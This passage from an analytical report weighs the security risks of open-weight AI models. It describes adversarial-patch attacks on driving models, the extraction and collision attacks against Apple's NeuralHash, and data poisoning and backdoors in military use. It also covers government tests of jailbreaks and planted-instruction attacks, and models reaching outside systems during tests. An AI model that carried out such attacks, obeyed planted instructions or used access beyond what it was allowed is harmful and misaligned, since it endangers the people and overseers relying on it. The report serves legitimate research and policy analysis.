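Several later studies of openpilot placed the attack on another vehicle instead of the road. In a simulator, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2022) put a patch on the back of a vehicle and made the openpilot car behind it leave its lane.

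Chen and colleagues tested a newer version of openpilot, 0.9.7, to see whether other safety features could prevent a crash once a patch had fooled the model. They changed the model's outputs directly, by amounts that patches had produced in earlier studies, so their results don't show whether those patches would still fool the newer model. They simulated six traffic situations, such as a car ahead braking suddenly, and a driver who usually took 2.5 seconds to react.

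The effect of a patch on automatic braking depended largely on whether the brakes had their own sensor. Suppose a car at 50 mph is coming up behind another at 30 mph. In the study's braking system, the brakes first engage when the cars are 5.9 seconds from colliding, at a distance of about 53 metres. If a patch makes the gap look 15 metres longer, one of the errors the researchers used, brakes that rely on the model will not engage until the real gap is 38 metres, 4.2 seconds before a collision. Brakes with an independent sensor will still engage on time.

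Chen and colleagues found openpilot highly vulnerable, but ordinary safety features and human drivers sometimes prevented accidents better than a machine-learning defence. Attacks on steering were harder to stop than attacks on speed, although very alert drivers did noticeably better. openpilot also braked late and hard in some runs without any attack, so the attack didn't cause all of the danger.

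Other parts of a driving system can compensate for a model's mistakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites tests in which attacks made a model miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the car, because the software that tracks objects and plans the route made up for the errors. An attack's success rate against the model alone can therefore greatly overstate the danger on the road.

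*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested attacks on complete driving systems in a simulator. Attacks that made a car stop when it shouldn't often worked on several systems, while attacks with other aims had to be tailored more to each system. If this also holds on real roads, an attacker with access only to a public model would find it easier to stop a car that runs a private system than to steer it.

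Attacks on models that plan the car's whole path have also worked on hardware. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a test vehicle that was programmed to go straight and then shown a sequence of patches on a phone screen. At both test locations, the vehicle followed the directions in the patches, whether left, right or straight.

*Off the Rails* (2026) reports a smaller effect on newer planning models in a benchmark based on recorded drives. On one drive, a patch doubled the DiffusionDrive model's collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3%, but never sent the car off the road or into the wrong lane. That increase could mean just one extra collision in six trials. The rate of dangerous near-collisions rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

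### NeuralHash: a closed model on everyone's device

Apple designed NeuralHash to check pictures on a user's device before they were uploaded to iCloud. The model turns each picture into a 96-bit hash, which the system compares with the hashes of known abuse images. Unlike the file hashes used to check downloads, NeuralHash is supposed to give similar pictures the same or nearly the same hash, so a resized copy of a known image should still match.

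Apple didn't release its perceptual hashing model openly, but Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted it from a Mac for *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. They could then read its weights and test it as often as they liked.

NeuralHash first reduces a picture to 128 numbers. It then calculates 96 weighted sums of those numbers and records the sign of each sum as one bit of the hash. If the bits were random, two unrelated pictures would match about once in 8 × 10²⁸ comparisons. But an attacker who has the weights can alter the picture, as with the payment filter, to push each sum up or down until all 96 signs match those of a chosen target.

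Struppek and colleagues tried to alter 10,000 ordinary pictures so that each one's hash matched that of a dog photograph. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs in place of Apple's database and chose the closest hash as each picture's target. They forced an exact match for 91% of the pictures, after an average of about 1,200 small changes. Many altered pictures had patches of odd colour, some easy to see.

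An attacker could use false matches to make innocent people look guilty or to flood the system with false alarms. The attacker would need hashes from the real database, but Apple's devices stored these only in encrypted form. Human reviewers might also have checked flagged pictures before anyone acted on them. The experiment shows that the model was easy to fool, but it didn't test the rest of Apple's detection system.

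The opposite attack, changing an abuse image so that it no longer matches, doesn't require a particular target hash. Struppek and colleagues could change a picture's hash with gradients and with some standard image edits. The edits don't use the weights, so keeping the model secret would not have prevented that form of evasion.

A company that puts a model on millions of devices should therefore assume that attackers can read its weights, even if it never published them. Extraction takes skill, but only one person has to do it and share the result. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the company controls the system under attack, so it can send every device a new model and make attackers start again, at least until someone extracts the new one.

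### Commercial models in military systems

Armed forces are also adopting general-purpose commercial models. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* describes a new US task force that will assess how to run models from OpenAI, Google and others on the most secret Pentagon and NSA networks. According to Ondrejka's *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026), a June 2026 presidential memorandum committed the US government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay".

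Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap*, an AI Now Institute paper, that using foundation models for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets brings exploitable weaknesses into military systems. Foundation models are general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. Mistakes in these military uses can kill civilians or escalate a conflict.

Khlaaf and colleagues note that an adversary can download the same commercial models or pay for access to them, look for inputs that defeat them, and try those inputs on the military version. The inputs may also defeat safeguards added by fine-tuning. Outsiders can poison the web pages that developers use as training data, and the many people who label data or rate a model's answers could plant flaws too. Military and other safety-critical systems normally require a record of where every component came from, but no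 one can supply this for a model trained on much of the web. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that armed forces may need to keep their systems separate from commercial models.

They don't blame open weights in particular. They think restricting the publication of weights would achieve little, because attackers can extract training data and even weights by querying a model. They overstate how easy extraction is, since the attack in one paper they cite recovered only part of a production language model. They also say researchers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models, but in the experiments by Xu's team, a string prepared on an open model rarely worked on the newer closed ones.

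The military can run its model on a private network, where an adversary can't send it queries or read its answers. This rules out most black-box attacks and any model extraction that relies on such access. The operator can also log every request, limit what the model can access and require a person to approve its recommendations. These measures are a strong defense against an attacker who needs repeated access to the deployed system.

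Running a model on a private network gives less protection against an adversary who can prepare the attack elsewhere. Khlaaf and colleagues describe a contractor's product that writes targeting reports from open sources such as news and social media. An adversary could post text there designed to mislead the model, without needing access to the private network. If the system is based on an open-weight model, the adversary can first test the text on a downloaded copy. The transfer experiments suggest that this would help, though less than having the private weights would. A backdoor introduced during training would also remain in the model after it was moved to a private network.

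The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, has taken a position close to the one in the AI Now paper. Khlaaf and colleagues quote her as saying that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are not recommended for operational use. Khlaaf and colleagues accept that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes and could leak data through its outputs.

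Testing these arguments requires trials of complete military systems, including the documents the systems process and the people who check their output. Ondrejka, the chief technology officer of Onebrief, calls for test ranges where military AI tools can fail before a crisis. Onebrief sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges this commercial interest.

### Why a lack of known attacks is weak evidence

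Researchers carried out all the attacks on driving systems and NeuralHash described here. None of these cases is an example of a hostile actor studying a public model's weights to defeat a high-stakes system.

Hostile actors may have easier methods. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used leaked credentials and ordinary software flaws, and someone who wants to cause a car crash doesn't need a machine-learning model. Attacks on models could also have happened without anyone recognising them. An attacker who practises on a downloaded model leaves no trace on the victim's computers. If a car then leaves its lane, investigators may blame the driver or an ordinary software error, especially if the patch looks like dirt or has disappeared by the time they arrive.

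Victims often can't work out what an attacker used, even when they have good records. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the July intrusion, but Ondrejka notes that the company couldn't tell whether the agents ran on a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The answer became public because OpenAI identified the models as its own. Anthropic later disclosed three more cases in which its models had reached outside systems during tests, and in two of them the affected organisations hadn't noticed. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have an added reason not to disclose attacks they detect, since the attacker could learn from a public report what worked.

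If each successful attack had a 20% chance of being discovered, correctly explained and made public, the chance of hearing about none of three attacks would be 0.8³, or 51%. With 20 attacks, it would be about 1%. Public silence would then be good evidence against a long series of successful attacks, but only weak evidence against one or two.

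## Official evaluations and expert views on what openness adds to the risk

An experiment can show that someone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards. It can't show how much harm would follow, because criminals may already have other tools that do the same job, and their potential victims can download the model too. Governments and developers therefore try to estimate the marginal risk of a release:

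marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term covers everything people could use instead, including closed models, older open models and ordinary hacking tools. Suppose criminals with existing tools would break into 1,000 companies next year. A new open model leads to 80 more break-ins, but companies that use it to find and fix their own weaknesses prevent 50. The marginal risk is then 30 break-ins. If the companies prevented 100, the marginal risk would be −20, and the release would make people safer. A laboratory test that removed the model's safeguards on every attempt would give the same result in both cases.

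The estimate also depends on how freely attackers can use the closed models. An attacker gains little from an open model that is weaker than a closed one they can already misuse. But if the closed model's filters reliably stop them, the weaker open model may be the best they can get. Attackers could also steal a closed model's weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

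Like Wallace and colleagues, they warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up. If each of ten releases raises expected harm by 5% over the previous level, the total increase is 63%. Developers who compare each model only with its predecessor will miss this, so they also need to compare it with a baseline from a fixed earlier date.

### The International AI Safety Report

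More than 100 experts contributed to the international report, which summarises research for governments and makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues conclude that users can remove safeguards from an open model much more easily than from a closed one, which agrees with the experiments on tampering. They say many users lack the skill or the motive to do so, and that the main concern is highly motivated attackers. However, an attacker without the skill can download a copy that someone else has already uncensored.

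Bengio and colleagues also write that malicious actors may be able to use open models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. They cite one source, the 2023 preprint that introduced GCG. The attack strings GCG produced worked on some closed models of that time, but Xu's team later found that strings prepared on an open model rarely worked on newer closed ones.

The experiments in *One Leak Away* provide much stronger evidence for private models derived from public ones. So the claim is well supported if "similar" means a fine-tuned copy of an open model, but poorly supported if it means a leading closed model from another developer.

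### Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing as agents built on leading American models.

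These attacks used only prompts, so the testers' access to the weights doesn't explain why the DeepSeek models failed. Poor safety training is a more likely cause. One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so its separate result would be a useful check, but NIST's announcement gives only the combined figure. If that figure is a simple average of all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none, which is still far below DeepSeek's 94%.

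The announcement also has a political purpose. In it, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cites the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. That purpose may have affected which comparisons the announcement emphasised, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

In July 2026, CAISI published a more detailed evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before. The table gives some of the scores from that evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are open-weight, and the other three models are closed.

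| Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | Not tested | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 32% (estimate) | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
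| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but well behind the best closed models at hacking. CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get versions with the filters on. For an attacker using those versions, the closed models' lead may therefore be smaller than the table shows, and GLM-5.2 may even do better on tasks that the filters block.

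CAISI then tested safeguards, this time with the closed models' filters on. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working attack but don't mention a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

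The comparison combines the effects of filters and refusal training. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.AI might use in its service, while the American models had both filters and trained refusals. Only an open model lets users discard its filters, but weak refusals are a training fault that a closed model could share. Testing the American models with their filters off would have shown how much of the gap came from training.

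Results for different open models suggest that training matters a lot, since openness can't explain differences between models whose weights are all public. None of 31 publicly known attacks made GLM-5.2 obey instructions planted in emails, calendar events or documents. It also held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed ones, against an automated attacker that kept inventing new attacks.

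CAISI didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed. It notes that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts. The model is therefore at least as easy to misuse as CAISI's results indicate. The results are most useful to a company that wants to deploy GLM-5.2 unaltered.

### An open model attacks a simulated company

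Later in July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same round (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it in an average of 20 tasks.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempt. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs.

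Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying without losing an account. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. But the true rate is very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45% (at 95% confidence). The simulation was also easier than a real attack. UK AISI / CAISI gave the model access to the network at the start, deliberately included a route to the goal, and had nobody defending the network. In a real company, the first failed attempt might set off an alarm.

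### How far open models trail closed ones

CAISI compares models given different tests by placing them on a common scale, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, one with 400 more points would solve it 91% of the time. An open model's lag is the time since the leading closed models had about the same score.

| Estimate | Lag |
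|---|---|
| Epoch AI in 2024, several tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI in 2025, general ability | About 12 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 in June 2026, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 in June 2026, hacking | About 4 months |

The 2024 range comes from *Beyond the Binary*, the 2025 figure from Bengio and colleagues, and the result for DeepSeek V4 Pro from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in general ability, and to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in hacking ability.

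The lag appears to be shrinking, but the estimates use different methods, and the last three rows describe only two models. The estimated lag also depends on the test. GLM-5.2 roughly equalled Opus 4.8 on the science questions, where all five models scored above 90%, but did much worse on PortBench. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't have trained on its tasks. Z.AI rated its model's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, while CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6's on a private test. An estimate based mainly on public tests could therefore make the lag look too short.

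The lag matters because it gives defenders time. When a closed model first becomes able to find a certain kind of software flaw, its developer can let software companies use the model before attackers have anything comparable. If an open model catches up after four months, a company that installs the fixes within two months is safe from those flaws, while one that takes six is exposed for two months. Owners of neglected servers, such as many that run old versions of Ollama, may gain nothing from the delay.

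A delay is harder to use against other dangers. A software update cannot make people less vulnerable to a virus, for example, so the time would help only if people used it for other precautions, such as the checks on DNA orders that Tse and colleagues mention.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. As CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports, the companies accepted that these models carry "real and distinct risks". But they argued that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

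Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that publishing weights helps people build safeguards. CBS News quotes him as finding the opposite "at least as likely". His statement is cautious and addresses only part of the letter, since defenders could benefit from open models even if safeguards became harder to build. Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, NVIDIA sells the chips that run both kinds, and Google publishes open models and sells closed ones.

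The July attack on Hugging Face supports the companies' argument about defence. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack, safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable blocked the work because it looked like an attempt to build an exploit. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A company that runs a model on its own machines also doesn't have to send its logs, which may contain passwords, to an outside firm.

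This is only one case, and developers of closed models could respond by giving verified security teams less restricted versions. But a team under attack needs help within hours, so it would need approval in advance. Anyone can use an open model immediately, including the attacker.

The debate covers vulnerabilities in both ordinary software and the models themselves. Defenders can use an open model to find errors in ordinary software, which programmers can usually fix. Flaws in the model itself are much harder to fix, which is one reason Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently favours attackers in jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their conclusion is compatible with the claim that open models help companies repair browsers and servers.

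They also limit their conclusion to current models and methods of analysis. They think the danger from jailbreaks may be modest for now, because current models can do only limited harm, but expect it to grow as models become more capable. They don't recommend any particular level of openness, but suggest that an intermediate one, such as public weights and training code with private data, may suit some uses best.

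### Nathan Lambert's second thoughts

The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026 as exceptionally good at finding software flaws. That autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects AI*, replied that if Anthropic had accidentally released the model's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He argued that attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden jump. His evidence was that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and that more than a month after the release of its weights there was little public sign of change.

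A wave of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities followed, which people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He conceded that he had understated the turbulence ahead by using the word "fine", and that some safety researchers had described the problem reasonably. He still expects people to muddle through, at considerable expense, and sees open models as a balance between attackers and defenders.

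Lambert also argues that a flaw can't do harm on its own. He cites a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, which lowers the risk, but criminals have a lot of experience getting people to click on links.

The October disclosures don't show who was right. A disclosure often means that a well-meaning person found and reported a flaw, so a sudden increase may partly reflect defenders' success. Lambert's post also doesn't establish that open models, rather than closed ones, found the flaws or carried out the attacks he mentions.

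His original argument is also weak because software companies had several months between the announcement of Mythos and the release of GLM-5.3's weights to find and fix flaws with increasingly capable closed models. If Anthropic had published Mythos in April, attackers would have had it before those repairs, so it might have done much more damage even if GLM-5.3 turns out to do little.

### Staged release and tests of altered versions

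Staged release is one proposal that falls between publishing a model at once and never publishing it. A developer gives progressively larger groups access to the model before releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners tested it first in controlled settings, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Even a short interval between launch and the release of the weights can be useful. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, and the British and American institutes published their assessment on 23 July.

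Staged release makes researchers and defenders outside the chosen groups wait, and the developer decides who gets early access. The last step still can't be undone, so the earlier ones reduce risk only if the developer fixes the problems they reveal or is willing to cancel the release. A competitor may also publish a similar model in the meantime. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish, with hardly any testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

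Tse and colleagues also want developers to tamper with their own models before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to give outside auditors full access to the weights. They argue that developers should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because users can discard an open model's filters. Under their proposal, a model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

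Such tests require skilled staff and a lot of computing, which a small developer may not have. They also create a deliberately dangerous copy of the model that the developer must keep from leaking. The results go out of date as attackers find better fine-tuning methods or connect the model to new tools. Because Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, two developers with the same test results could reach different decisions.

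*Beyond the Binary* proposes a stricter rule, under which developers release an advanced model only if there is credible evidence that they can control its risks. This rule can conflict with a decision based on marginal risk. Suppose a new model gives dangerous help with chemical weapons, but no more than an open model that people can already download. Its marginal risk may be close to zero, yet it would fail the stricter rule. The rule prevents a series of small increases in risk from adding up, but it may also block a useful model without making anyone safer.

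### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Better evidence could settle some of this dispute.

| Disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Do open models help attackers or defenders more? | Incident records that identify the models each side used |
| Does practising on an open model help against the leading closed ones? | Transfer tests on current models |
| How long do defenders have before open models catch up? | Repeated private tests, compared with how quickly companies install fixes |
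| How much would an open Mythos have changed in April 2026? | Records of which flaws defenders fixed before GLM-5.3's release, though nobody can rerun the events |

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Two people could agree that a release would cause 30 extra break-ins and still disagree about whether cheaper AI for hospitals and small businesses justified them, especially since those harmed may not be those who benefit. They could also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The companies behind the July letter ask governments not to prohibit open weights, which leaves critics to show harm, while *Beyond the Binary* puts the burden on the developer.

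People also differ in how much weight they give to a small chance of disaster. A developer can open a closed model later but can't recall an open one, which is a reason to wait when the evidence is poor. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, for example if a company suffers a break-in that it could have prevented with the model.
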